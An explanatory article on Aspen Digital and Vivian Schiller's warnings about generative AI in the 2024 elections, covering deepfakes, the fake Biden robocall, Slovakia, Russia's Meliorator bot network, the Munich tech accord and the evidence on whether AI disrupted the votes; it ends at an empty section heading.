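# Vivian Schiller and Aspen Digital on what AI did to the 2024 elections

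## What did Schiller and Aspen Digital warn of before the 2024 votes?

Vivian Schiller led Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's programme on technology and media, during the 2024 elections. They were the first large round of national votes after generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, had reached the public. Many politicians, journalists and technologists expected the technology to do serious damage. Aspen Digital spent much of the year helping American election officials, newsrooms and technology companies prepare, and concluded in a retrospective that the worst cases had not occurred on a large scale.

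Schiller came to the subject from the news business. The Aspen Institute (2019), announcing her appointment, listed her time as chief executive of NPR, the American public radio network (2009 to 2011), chief digital officer of NBC News (2011 to 2013) and head of Twitter's global news effort. She had also run The New York Times's website. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 1949, was then merging its programmes on communications, cybersecurity and cities under one head, and she took over in January 2020. In 2026 she became chief executive of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy; the MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Vivian Schiller*, a short biography, credits her with founding Aspen Digital. Aspen Digital has no power over elections or companies. It brings people together and publishes advice, so it relied on others to act on its warnings.

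### Why 2024 looked like the first AI election

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google, Meta and several smaller firms soon followed with their own systems. The 2024 US presidential race was the first in which someone with no technical training could get a plausible news story or picture by typing a request. The Aspen Institute's *A new effort to strengthen US election resilience*, the launch statement of Aspen Digital's AI Elections Initiative, therefore opens with the phrase "first AI elections". The initiative ran briefings and meetings and produced checklists on AI risks. Its staff had interviewed more than 60 experts before deciding which dangers to focus on. They attached no probabilities to the dangers they listed, so the list is better read as informed worry than as a forecast.

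There were already examples of AI being used in elections. At a Columbia University conference in March 2024, speakers repeatedly cited a deepfake that had circulated in Slovakia just before the September 2023 vote (Aspen Digital, 2024). A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video of a person saying or doing something that did not happen. The Slovak one was a recording of a candidate apparently conspiring to rig the election. Dominika Hajdu of the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC said that it spread from Telegram to Facebook, where it was shared thousands of times, even though a careful listener could tell it was false. In Indonesia, someone had made a deepfake of the dictator Suharto, who had died 16 years earlier, urging people to vote. Campaigns were also using AI openly. Fortune (2024) described an app from Prabowo Subianto's presidential campaign that let Indonesians make pictures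 of themselves beside the candidate.

When pollsters in eight countries asked about fakes made with AI, 84 percent of respondents said they were worried. In a survey of AI researchers, 86 percent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. *Don't Panic Yet*, a later paper that argues the fears were overblown, reports both figures.

Early in 2024, Schiller told John Peabody, an Aspen Institute colleague, that the year's elections would decide the leadership for more than 4 billion people (Peabody's *Preparing for the AI Election Impact* also mentions a count of 83 elections). The Institute of Global Politics (2024), Aspen Digital's partner at Columbia, wrote of roughly 2 billion voters in 80 countries, and the Aspen Ideas Festival's *Vivian Schiller*, a speaker page from Schiller's own institute, also gives 2 billion. *AI and the 2024 elections* (Guterman, 2024)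 lists at least 64 countries with about 49 percent of the world's population. The two totals need not conflict. Schiller's wording fits a count of everyone living in the countries holding elections, about half the world's population, including children and others who cannot vote, while 2 billion is closer to the number of people casting ballots.

### The three risks

The launch statement warned of threats ranging from malware aimed at election systems to the automated harassment of officials. By June 2024 the initiative's advisory council, which included staff of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as civil-rights lawyers and election experts, had narrowed the list to three risks. Klon Kitchen, one of its chairs, said in the Aspen Digital announcement that the council chose these areas because misuse of AI added a risk of its own in each.

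Hyperlocal voter suppression uses false messages about when, where or how to vote to lower turnout in particular communities. Aspen Digital's *Hyperlocal Voter Suppression* (2024) describes a hypothetical text message claiming that voters are waiting six hours at Peace Elementary. Someone who votes there and has to be at work by noon may well give up, and people who vote elsewhere never see the message. The checklist's other hypothetical examples include a fake newspaper, the Charlotte Tribune, telling readers they will need two forms of identification, and conversational robocalls about road closures.

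Spreading false information about voting is an old trick that doesn't require AI. During Texas's presidential primary in 2020, the Brennan Center recounts, robocalls told people that voting would take place a day later than it did. In 2018 and 2020, operatives spread false claims among Latino voters that immigration officers were patrolling polling places. Generative AI makes it easier to tailor each message to its target, since one person can now produce hundreds of versions with the right school and street in each. Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, said at Columbia that an inflammatory message used to repel many of the people who saw it, which restrained the sender. That restraint disappears when a message reaches only the reader it was written for. Such a message may also go undetected by platforms, because some of their systems look for content that is going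 viral, and a lie meant for a single neighbourhood may never spread far enough to trigger them.

The second risk, language-based influence operations, applies the same economics to voters whose main language is not English. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert, effort to shift public opinion or behaviour. In this case, the people running it use AI to write with convincing slang and idiom in languages they do not know well. They might dub a short video into Vietnamese to discourage voting, or try to steer a Tagalog discussion on a messaging app. Aspen Digital's *Language-Based Influence Operations* (2024) names Korean, Hindi, Tagalog, Vietnamese and Arabic speakers as groups that manipulators had not previously made a priority. The reasoning is that these communities were too small to be worth a translator's time, but AI removes the need for a translator. They also have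 fewer news outlets in their own languages where they can check a claim. The checklist adds that people may more readily believe a falsehood in the language they prefer, which is plausible, but it cites no study to support this.

Deepfaked public figures were the risk most people already had in mind. The best example in Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures* (2024) is a fake recording of a secretary of state, the official who oversees elections in most American states, plotting to alter the vote totals. Such a recording would undermine trust in the count rather than change opinions of the candidates. The checklist also covers real material with small changes, such as a genuine speech cut to make a candidate seem unwell, and a fake phone call that no voter would hear, in which the cloned voice of a state elections director tells a county official to change procedures.

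### Why a local race worried Lawson more

Josh Lawson, who ran the initiative, was less concerned about deepfakes in a presidential race than in a local one. In the interview with Peabody, he argued that many reporters and campaign staff have every reason to expose a fake video of a presidential candidate. But local newsrooms have shrunk so much that there may be nobody to expose a fake of a county candidate, who may have no way to correct the record before polling day.

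Clint Watts, who headed Microsoft's threat analysis centre, reached a similar view from watching Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations. Watts told the Columbia audience that when a fake video appears in public, someone usually recognises the footage and posts the original. People on their own are easier to fool, and audio is harder to judge than video because it contains fewer clues. Watts expected most fakes to be crude and the simplest ones to spread most widely. In the preceding months, the most effective Russian technique had been to put a real news organisation's logo on a picture. The panel's moderator agreed that a spectacular deepfake of a presidential candidate was unlikely to have a huge impact, and worried more about messages on private apps that outsiders cannot see. The moderator was almost certainly Schiller, because although the transcript does not give a name, a photograph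 in Aspen Digital's *A.I. Election Threat is Significant* (2024) shows her on stage with the three panellists.

Slovakia doesn't fit this argument well. The fake there concerned a national vote, so plenty of people should have been ready to challenge it, but it came out in the day or two before polling, when Slovak law forbids campaigning, and a race's prominence helps only if there is time to respond. Lawson did not claim that presidential races were safe, either. Small changes in turnout in a few places can decide them, and text messages can produce such changes without journalists noticing. He was also "quite concerned" about the liar's dividend, which is the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when everyone knows convincing fakes exist. A candidate caught on tape, for example, can say that a computer made the recording. Schiller told Peabody that this was already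 happening. She mentioned Slovakia and Argentina as places where AI had been used either to fake a candidate's words or to explain away something real and embarrassing, but did not say which had happened in each country.

### What Schiller said at Columbia

Schiller spoke before the first panel of the Columbia conference, which she co-hosted on 28 March 2024. She warned of language tools that mislead minority communities, cloned voices that discourage people from voting, and fake images at critical moments, all dangers that the checklists would set out three months later. She also said that even if no fake fools anyone, it becomes easier to dismiss evidence altogether, and that we could end up in a world where "everyday people will simply stop believing anything they see" or hear. She called that "more terrifying than anything else I can think of" and part of the autocrat's playbook. The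 quotations come from a machine transcript with at least one obvious error, a reference to 85 billion people holding elections, but a second machine transcript from Aspen Digital has the same words in these passages.

This fear is related to the liar's dividend but broader. The liar's dividend benefits a particular person who has something to hide and denies it. Schiller was describing the general condition that makes such denials work, which could do harm even when nobody is lying, for instance if voters ignored a true notice that their polling place had moved. Chertoff made a similar point later that afternoon, saying that people who have learned about deepfakes may decide that everything is a deepfake, which gives corrupt leaders licence to do as they like.

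A campaign of warnings about fakes could itself make people doubt real evidence, which was what Schiller feared most. Her colleagues saw this risk, and Aspen Digital advised against teaching the public to spot deepfakes, partly because the technology was improving too fast and partly because the lessons might "promote unhealthy suspicion". Lawson hoped that voters would come to treat deepfakes like spam, "around, annoying, but not alarming", but conceded that this would take time.

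Some research suggests that Schiller was at least worried about the right kind of mistake. *Don't Panic Yet*, which is skeptical of the alarm about AI, cites a meta-analysis of studies in 40 countries with more than 194,000 participants. On average, people were good at telling false news from true, and when they erred, they tended to doubt true news. This falls well short of believing nothing, and it does not show that AI makes the doubt any worse.

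Schiller also offered hope. She had begun the speech by calling the "capacity to absorb and adapt to change" a key measure of a democracy, and she said that Americans had come together in good faith through earlier disruptions and could do so again. She gave little evidence for this in the speech. In the earlier interview she had cited Taiwan, where one report found that disinformation rose by 40 percent before the presidential vote of January 2024 and the election was still free and fair. But Taiwan has had years of practice against operations from mainland China. Aspen Digital's write-up of 2 April, which has the words "Not Insurmountable" under its headline, quotes only the hopeful part of the speech, in a tidied form that changes "capacity" to "ability". It omits the passage about people who stop believing anything.

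The most quoted line of the day, "Anybody who's not worried is not paying attention", came from Hillary Clinton, the former Secretary of State, when she was asked how alarmed she was. *Don't Panic Yet* lists the line among the alarmist predictions and cites it to "Aspen Digital, 2024", presumably because Aspen Digital had published it, so a reader could easily mistake it for the organisation's own view. Clinton was speaking partly from experience. She said the people who made false videos about her around the 2016 election had to film a lookalike from behind, whereas now they could simply use her face.

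Two other speakers worried more about fake people than fake recordings. Yasmin Green, who ran Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies threats to open societies, said automated accounts were already posting harmless comments on news sites to build a history that looked human. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, described a demonstration in which the user invents one voter, such as a Hispanic mother of two, and has the computer write a program that generates 500 variants of different ages, sexes and races, all pressing the same cause. He said a person at home could do this in a day, and he expected the problem to get much worse, perhaps not by November but certainly by the next election cycle.

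## Did AI disrupt the 2024 elections?

After the 2024 elections, Aspen Digital concluded that AI had mostly not disrupted them. In *The First AI Elections*, a short introduction to the organisation's retrospective, Tom Latkowski and Schiller wrote that AI "did not deliver an outsized disruption" and that the worst cases did not happen, "at least, not at scale". Some people were calling AI "the dog that didn't bark", after a Sherlock Holmes story in which a watchdog's silence is the clue, but Latkowski and Schiller thought this "isn't entirely true".

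Their introduction credits the retrospective to "our team". Aspen Digital published the full text without a byline or a date. The text refers to Germany's 2025 election as upcoming, so the team probably finished it between the US vote in November 2024 and the German vote in February 2025. In a closing note, the team said it had used generative AI to help edit the text and think of a headline.

In its recap, Aspen Digital described AI's impact as "uneven and far more subtle than anticipated" and offered four main cases. It claimed an effect on an election or on the wider public in only two, Slovakia and a Russian network of fake accounts, and those two claims have the least support.

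### The robocall in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people answered the phone and heard what sounded like President Biden telling them to "save your vote for the November election". The message implied that they couldn't vote in both elections.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, describes how this happened in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He emailed it to a New Orleans street magician, who made the recording with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions a little over an hour later. The magician's fee was $150. Kramer had asked a calling firm for about 25,000 calls, and it placed 9,581. He also had the calls display the phone number of a former chair of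 the state Democratic Party, who was running the campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Strangers began ringing that number within minutes.

The cloned voice was only part of the deception. Kramer chose a local number because people are more likely to answer one, and he sent the calling firm a list of likely Democratic voters. The FCC fined him $6 million under a 2009 law against false caller ID, which applies regardless of the message's content. It counted $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the offence was serious. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls for the scheme, settled for $1 million.

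A jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges on 13 June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had faced 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer admitted ordering the calls and testified that he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. But the FCC had evidence that he told the magician the calls could not be traced, and he came forward only after the magician had spoken to the press. His defence also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll without the national party's approval, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. If the jury acquitted him on those grounds,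 the verdict would be little evidence of whether the call misled anyone.

Kramer said he would not pay the fine. He also lost a federal civil case by default because he never appeared in court. The League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, reported that the judge awarded damages to three voters and permanently barred him from running such calls. In a settlement with the League, two of the companies involved accepted that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters".

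Nobody has established how many people stayed at home because of the fake Biden call. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, were doubtful in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), because they thought the trick depended on voters believing that the president was personally phoning them. But voters had only to believe that Biden had recorded the message, since American campaigns often use recorded messages from politicians. At least one person apparently believed the call was from him, as the FCC describes a woman who told the former party chair that she had received a call from President Biden and wanted to come off the list.

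### Did a fake recording decide Slovakia's election?

Aspen Digital wrote that the Slovak recording went viral, "costing him the election". If that is right, one of the worst cases had already happened three months before 2024 began, and it would be odd to count it as an isolated incident.

A fake recording had Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, discussing election fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) traced how it spread in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posted it on Telegram just after noon on 28 September 2023, where it got about 13,000 views. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, put it on Facebook at around three o'clock, and his posts drew about 50,000 more. The police issued a warning about an hour later, and a fact-checker at the news agency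 AFP published a rebuttal shortly before ten that night. The fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views. Some of those will have been repeat views or views by people who didn't believe the recording, and the figure leaves out views through chain emails and private groups.

Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won. Part of the suspicion about the recording came from the exit polls, which had put Šimečka ahead. But exit polls ask people how they have just voted, and the recording had already been circulating for two days, so any votes it changed should have shown up in both the polls and the count. The gap between them therefore points to a problem with the polls. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) suggest in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that Fico's supporters tended to distrust pollsters and were less willing to talk to them.

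De Nadal and Jančárik call the idea of an election swung by a deepfake "reductive". They point to years of pro-Russian propaganda, weariness with the war in Ukraine, and a government only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted. More than half the population already believed stories about election manipulation. These are good reasons to think Fico could have won anyway, though their commentary did not measure the recording's effect. They also recognise that widespread suspicion of fraud could have made a recording about fraud more convincing.

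The evidence for the opposite case is no stronger. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper from early 2024, argues that the fake played "a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters", but calls its own analysis speculative because so little data was available. To show that the recording cost Šimečka the election, researchers would at least need to compare voters who heard it with similar voters who did not. None of these works makes that comparison, so Aspen Digital stated a guess as fact.

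### An image aimed at one politician

The recap also cites a case from Bangladesh, a conservative, majority-Muslim country, where someone made a fake picture of the opposition politician Rumeen Farhana wearing a bikini. Aspen Digital described this as sexual harassment and did not claim that it affected the result.

It is hard to see how it could have, because Farhana's party boycotted the vote of January 2024 and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's party won an overwhelming majority. In *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*, Ingram discusses a different Bangladeshi fake, in which a computer-generated newsreader accused American diplomats of interfering in the election. He concludes that it is unclear whether that video or any other misinformation made a difference.

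The harm to Farhana does not depend on whether the fake changed any votes. A sexual fake can humiliate a woman and discourage her and others who see it from taking part in politics. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay take this harm seriously and worry that attention to whether AI swings elections distracts from it.

### Meliorator's 100,000 followers

Aspen Digital used its strongest language about Meliorator, software for running fake personas on social media. It called Meliorator "a more insidious use of AI" and wrote that Russia-backed operators had deployed it "to significant effect". Some of the fake accounts had more than 100,000 followers.

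The main public account of Meliorator is an advisory of 9 July 2024 from American, Canadian and Dutch agencies, the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). People connected to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, used the software on X, formerly Twitter. An operator picked a type of person, and the software filled in a location, a biography and political opinions. It could then make the persona post, repost, comment and like on command. Some accounts had full profiles with AI-generated photographs and did most of the posting. Others were almost blank and mainly liked what had already been shared. A third group, which the FBI considered the most convincing, used data collected from the web and had no ties to AI.

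The figure of 100,000 followers seems to come from a misreading. According to the advisory, most of the accounts the bots *followed* had more than 100,000 followers. Following popular accounts made the bots look like ordinary users but gave them no audience of their own.

The network was also fairly small. The Justice Department announced it had searched 968 accounts and seized two internet domains, and X suspended the remaining accounts. The sample posts the department published date from October and November 2023, and nearly all concern the war in Ukraine, often with a video of Vladimir Putin. The post most closely related to an American election was a reply to a candidate for federal office. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department reported how many people saw the posts or whether they changed anyone's opinion, so neither document appears to support the claim of a "significant effect".

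### Where the three research findings came from

The recap also cites unnamed "researchers analyzing these first AI elections" who found that half of AI deepfakes are not deceptive, that deceptive content can thrive without AI, and that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. Kapoor and Narayanan had reported the same three findings in the same order, so their study is almost certainly the source.

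They sorted all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections by whether someone had meant to deceive. A fabricated statement by a candidate counted as deceptive, but parody and speeches that a campaign had openly translated with AI did not. The cases split evenly, 39 to 39. Campaigning was the most common non-deceptive use, and in 19 of 22 such cases the aim seemed to be to improve campaign material. One candidate in California, who had lost his voice to laryngitis, typed messages that an AI clone of his voice read to voters.

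Aspen Digital made this finding sound a little better than it is by adding the words "benign and beneficial". Kapoor and Narayanan had warned against that reading. A chatbot that gives someone the wrong voting information falls in the non-deceptive half because nobody intended to mislead, but the voter is still misinformed. Kapoor and Narayanan also had to correct an earlier version that said most AI use was not deceptive. That is true only if one excludes four financial scams, in which case 39 of the remaining 74 cases were not deceptive.

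So much of the material may have been honest because the people making it wanted to avoid legal and reputational consequences. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make such content, found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it for promotion, for this reason. If that explanation is right, the honest share could fall quickly in a place where nobody expects those consequences.

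For the second finding, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. For the Biden robocall, an impersonator could have read Kramer's script for about what the magician was paid. Cruder methods worked too. Someone cut the word "not" from a genuine video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi to make him appear to predict his opponent's victory. One case in WIRED's database turned out to be a hired actor whom the magazine had mistaken for AI.

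This comparison is convincing for a single fake, but Aspen Digital's first two risks concerned large numbers of fakes tailored to particular neighbourhoods or languages. At $200 each, 500 different recordings would cost $100,000 to make by hand and very little with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the difficult part was always getting the message in front of people, not making it. That is a fair point about social media but a weaker one about phone calls, because Kramer's contractor reached thousands of homes in an evening.

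The third finding is really an argument. People look for information that suits what they already believe, so false stories mostly reach partisans who agree with them, and additional stories compete for the same attention. Simon and Altay make a similar case and cite research showing that a small, motivated fringe accounts for most exposure to such material. But the argument does little to address hyperlocal voter suppression, because voters don't seek out false closing times for their polling place, and they can believe a text message about a six-hour queue without having a political reason to.

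Kapoor and Narayanan limited their claim in ways that the recap did not. They thought it applied best to polarised, close races in which both parties already reach most voters. They proposed focusing on demand as a better way to diagnose the problem and find remedies, whereas Aspen Digital wrote that addressing demand is "far more impactful", which implies that the two approaches had been tried and compared. Kapoor and Narayanan also said they could not tell whether deepfakes were rarer than people expected or the database they used had many gaps. A similar German Marshall Fund list, which started in September 2023, had 133 entries.

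### What other reviews of the year found

Most people who looked back at 2024 agreed with Aspen Digital's general verdict. Simon and Altay collected many of the counts of AI-generated misinformation. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had meaningfully affected the results, but it did find people using AI to stir up hatred of politicians and spread confusion. Meta reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's major elections. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the American election, put the share at about 6 percent.

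The falsehoods that dominated the end of the American campaign did not depend on AI either. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact for *Not the AI election* that AI had not driven the invented stories about immigrants eating pets or the false claims about hurricane relief. But Daniel Schiff, another researcher in the article, thought deepfakes had been "seemingly quite effective" at stirring up hostility between the parties and cementing false impressions of candidates. Those effects could matter even if they changed few votes. *The apocalypse that wasn't* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) describes AI as being everywhere in the year's elections, with deepfakes and misinformation accounting for only part of its use.

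These reviews support one another less than their number suggests, because they share sources. Simon and Altay rely on Kapoor and Narayanan, the Turing Institute and Meta, and nearly all the reviews rely on fact-checkers and journalists. The share of fact-checked items that involved AI also measures only how common AI was among known falsehoods. It doesn't measure how much damage AI did, since one well-timed recording counts the same as a picture that nobody shared.

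### What nobody was in a position to see

All of these counts start with something a person noticed, a method that works reasonably well for finding a fake video of a president but poorly for a text message sent to 300 people.

The best evidence from private messaging comes from India, where Garimella and Chauchard examined 2 million WhatsApp messages. Simon and Altay report that 1,858 of them had gone viral, and that fewer than two dozen of those contained AI-generated content. That is reassuring about viral messages, but the study would not have detected a lie written for one neighbourhood. In Slovakia, Kőváry Sólymos traced the fake recording to a hidden Telegram account but no further.

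AI-written text is harder still to count. A fact-checker can show that a claim is false without knowing whether a person or a program wrote it, and if there is no sign of AI, the claim is counted as ordinary misinformation. Meta's "less than 1 percent" is therefore best read as the share that people could recognise as AI. Covert accounts can also go unexposed for a long time. RT had access to Meliorator as early as 2022, but the public advisory came out in July 2024.

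AI propaganda that went undetected did not necessarily have a large effect. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, there would be traces of it in the polls or in turnout. Their doubt is also reasonable because voters are hard to persuade with any technology. A review of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, eight months of online advertising to about 2 million persuadable voters produced only small differences in turnout. Hidden AI propaganda would have to have been far more effective than professional campaigns to change a national result.

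However, those experiments tested attempts to persuade or mobilise people. A false message that a polling place has moved works differently, because the recipient only has to believe a practical detail for a few hours. If a few hundred voters in one town went home because of such a message, the effect would not show up in national polls, and local officials might blame the weather for the low turnout. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out "strong, measurable effects" but not subtler ones. To look for local effects, researchers would have to compare turnout in each precinct with the messages its residents received, and most of those messages are on private phones.

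## What did the preparation of election officials and technology companies achieve?

In its recap, Aspen Digital credited "collaboration and early intervention" with reducing some of the harm AI could have done in 2024. Most of that work consisted of meetings and briefings. It began in January, when researchers and civil society groups met alongside a Knight Foundation conference and settled on the three risks. At the winter conference of the National Association of Secretaries of State, Aspen Digital briefed more than 250 election officials in a session that included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect election systems. It also held a day of briefings for journalists, a roundtable on voting access with more than 30 leaders, and a one-hour webinar on how the election and its certification would unfold.

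An audience of 250 is small compared with the thousands of local offices that run American elections. For the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026), researchers invited 8,760 local officials. Even if everyone at the briefing had been a local official, the audience would have equaled only about 3 percent of that number. Most attendees presumably worked for states and would have had to pass the advice on for it to reach counties.

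The advisory council had 33 members and three chairs. Aspen Digital's published membership list includes technology company staff, a former director of CISA and the head of an election consultancy, but it doesn't identify any member as a serving election official. The council's main product was the set of three checklists from June 2024, five months before the US vote.

### One false message, worked through

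Suppose 300 people in one neighbourhood get a text message on the morning of the election. It says that a burst pipe has closed Peace Elementary and that anyone registered there can vote the next day instead.

Most of what Aspen Digital asked of the election office has to happen before that morning. The office should have publicised its polling places and promoted early voting, since a false text can't stop someone who has already voted. It should use a .gov website, which only government bodies can have, and put a .gov link in every text it sends, so that a message without one looks odd. Once the false text is out, the office should update its website at once, alert local news outlets, and ask trusted local people, such as clergy or business owners, to spread the correction.

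The social media platform should have a dedicated channel for the office to report posts that repeat the claim. It should also search for such posts itself in places where the election is sensitive, and use AI to recognise the same story in different wording. Messaging services should ban local voter suppression, warn users to expect false messages about voting, and consider limiting how many messages a new account can send. The AI company whose software wrote the text should have a similar ban and watch for sudden bursts of requests for many versions of a message about polling places. If a voter asks its chatbot whether Peace Elementary is open, the answer should include a link to the election office.

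These are sensible measures, but the quick ones depend on somebody telling the office about the text, and voters who believe the text have no reason to report it. The AI company will see nothing unusual if the sender runs a free model on a home computer. The checklist also has no section for phone companies, although it includes interactive robocalls among its examples and the fake Biden message in New Hampshire reached voters by phone.

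The other two checklists are similar. Aspen Digital told election offices to agree in advance on how staff would verify a call giving orders, in case the voice was cloned, and to plan for a fake video of, say, a county election director accepting an envelope of cash. In the checklist on language, it asked AI companies to make sure their answers about elections did not vary with the language of the question.

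That last request is one of the few that anyone has since been able to check. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots and AI search summaries on practical questions about voting. Answers were mostly accurate, about 92 to 95 percent of the time, but accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so the companies had not fully solved the problem two years on. For most of the other requests, Aspen Digital's recap gives no figures on who carried them out.

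### What the technology companies promised

Twenty technology companies had already signed a public accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, and the number of signatories later grew to 27. Its eight commitments included assessing their own models, trying to detect deceptive AI content on their platforms, and telling the public what they were doing about it. Aspen Digital counted the accord among the year's achievements and said the companies had acted "with the encouragement of Aspen and others".

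The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* applies to AI-generated audio, video and images. It covers false information about when, where and how to vote only in those forms. A fake phone call about Peace Elementary would fall under it, but the text message would not, even if AI had written all 300 versions.

The accord had no penalties and no agreed measure of progress, and in 2024 the Brennan Center called its pledges "entirely unenforceable". The center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had reported in replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, updates on the accord's website, and answers to the center's own questions. About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner at least some information. Fewer than half posted an update, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average,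 a company's report covered about two thirds of the eight commitments.

The replies varied widely in quality. Google described its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what they were doing. ElevenLabs, whose software had produced the fake Biden recording, was one of only six companies to respond on all three occasions.

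The Brennan Center based its ratings on the companies' own accounts, so a good rating means only that a company described its work well. It concluded that outsiders often could not verify the reported progress, and proposed that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits. Lawrence Norden, who runs the Brennan Center's elections programme, sat on Aspen Digital's council, yet his organisation was much more critical of the companies than the recap was.

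### Did preparation keep the year quiet?

In the autumn of 2024, before the US vote, Schiller joined an online panel on whether the threat had materialised. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics wrote in its event description, *Has the AI Election Threat Materialized?*, that "perhaps the warnings did their job". After the election, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, made a fuller case that tens of thousands of news articles, announcements by police and celebrities, and the work of election officials had largely removed the element of surprise that a well-timed deepfake depends on.

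This is plausible, since someone who has heard about fake robocalls is more likely to be suspicious of one. But neither R Street nor Aspen Digital measured whether the warnings changed what voters did.

The incidents in Slovakia, Bangladesh and New Hampshire, which the recap calls isolated, all came before the Munich accord and the checklists. That timing may suggest that preparation worked, but early cases were also likely to be the best remembered, because they were new and journalists wrote about them all year.

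Attackers may not have tried very hard. The Russian network that used Meliorator was small, and most of its published posts were about Ukraine. In that case, the quiet could end whenever someone tries harder. This fits Linzer and Harper's (2025) warning in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the success of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

It is also possible that attackers tried but AI gave them little they didn't already have. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates suggest this, at least for single fakes. Federal officials had similarly thought AI was more likely to worsen existing threats than to create new ones, according to Nextgov's *Use AI to fight AI-generated election threats, report recommends*, a news story about the checklists.

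R Street gives the US result as another reason. Donald Trump won clearly on election night and Kamala Harris conceded the next day, so there was no long count, when a fake recording of an official altering the totals could have done the most damage. That helps explain the calm after the American vote, but not the calm in the months before it or the absence of major disruption in Britain and France.

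More than one of these explanations could be true, but each should leave different evidence. If preparation worked, there should be a record of failed attempts, such as false messages that counties corrected within the hour or accounts that AI companies shut down. Counties that took part in the training should also have done better than similar counties that didn't. If attackers made little effort, the companies' records should show few attempts even where nobody had prepared. If AI added little, AI-made fakes should have fooled no more people than handmade ones. And if the clear result prevented trouble, that trouble should appear in the next close election.

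Aspen Digital's recap includes no such comparison, but elections abroad allow a rough one. Aspen Digital's briefings and checklists were for American officials, yet the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI had meaningfully affected the British, French or European results either. Aspen Digital's programme is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the year was quiet everywhere. The comparison is weaker evidence about preparation in general, since the Munich accord applied worldwide and other countries took their own precautions.

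Aspen Digital was also assessing its own programme. Four of the eight funders it lists for the AI Elections Initiative had a seat on the council: the investor Arjun Gupta, and officers of the Packard Foundation, Stand Together and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Schiller now runs the McGovern Foundation, though she started well after the recap came out. Such ties are common among American nonprofits and don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to want outside evidence before giving the programme much credit.

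### Stronger rules or fewer?

Aspen Digital wrote that regulations and technological safeguards "remain underdeveloped" and must be a priority for future elections. The R Street Institute drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same quiet year. Twenty states had passed laws on AI in certain election messages, mostly within months of the vote, while bills in Congress had failed. R Street's *AI and the 2024 Election Series* described the problems these laws addressed as "largely hypothetical" and said legislators should re-examine whether the restrictions were necessary and effective.

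R Street did not include the state laws among its three reasons for the quiet year, but it did not show that they had no effect. Aspen Digital did not show that stronger rules would have prevented any of the incidents it described. The New Hampshire case partly supports both positions. The FCC could fine Kramer under an existing law against false caller ID, which suggests that older laws already cover some of the worst conduct, but he said he would not pay, and a jury acquitted him of the state charges.

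The R Street Institute's request for a review is reasonable, since a law that restricts political speech ought to do some good. But a quiet election is a weak reason to repeal the law if nobody knows why it was quiet. R Street itself sounded more worried before the midterms, when it wrote in *AI and Elections* that better tools raised concerns that the full harm could come in 2026. There was still no federal law on AI in elections that November, and Lia Merivaki, a political scientist at Washington State University, advised state and local governments to set their own rules.

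### What support officials had by November 2026

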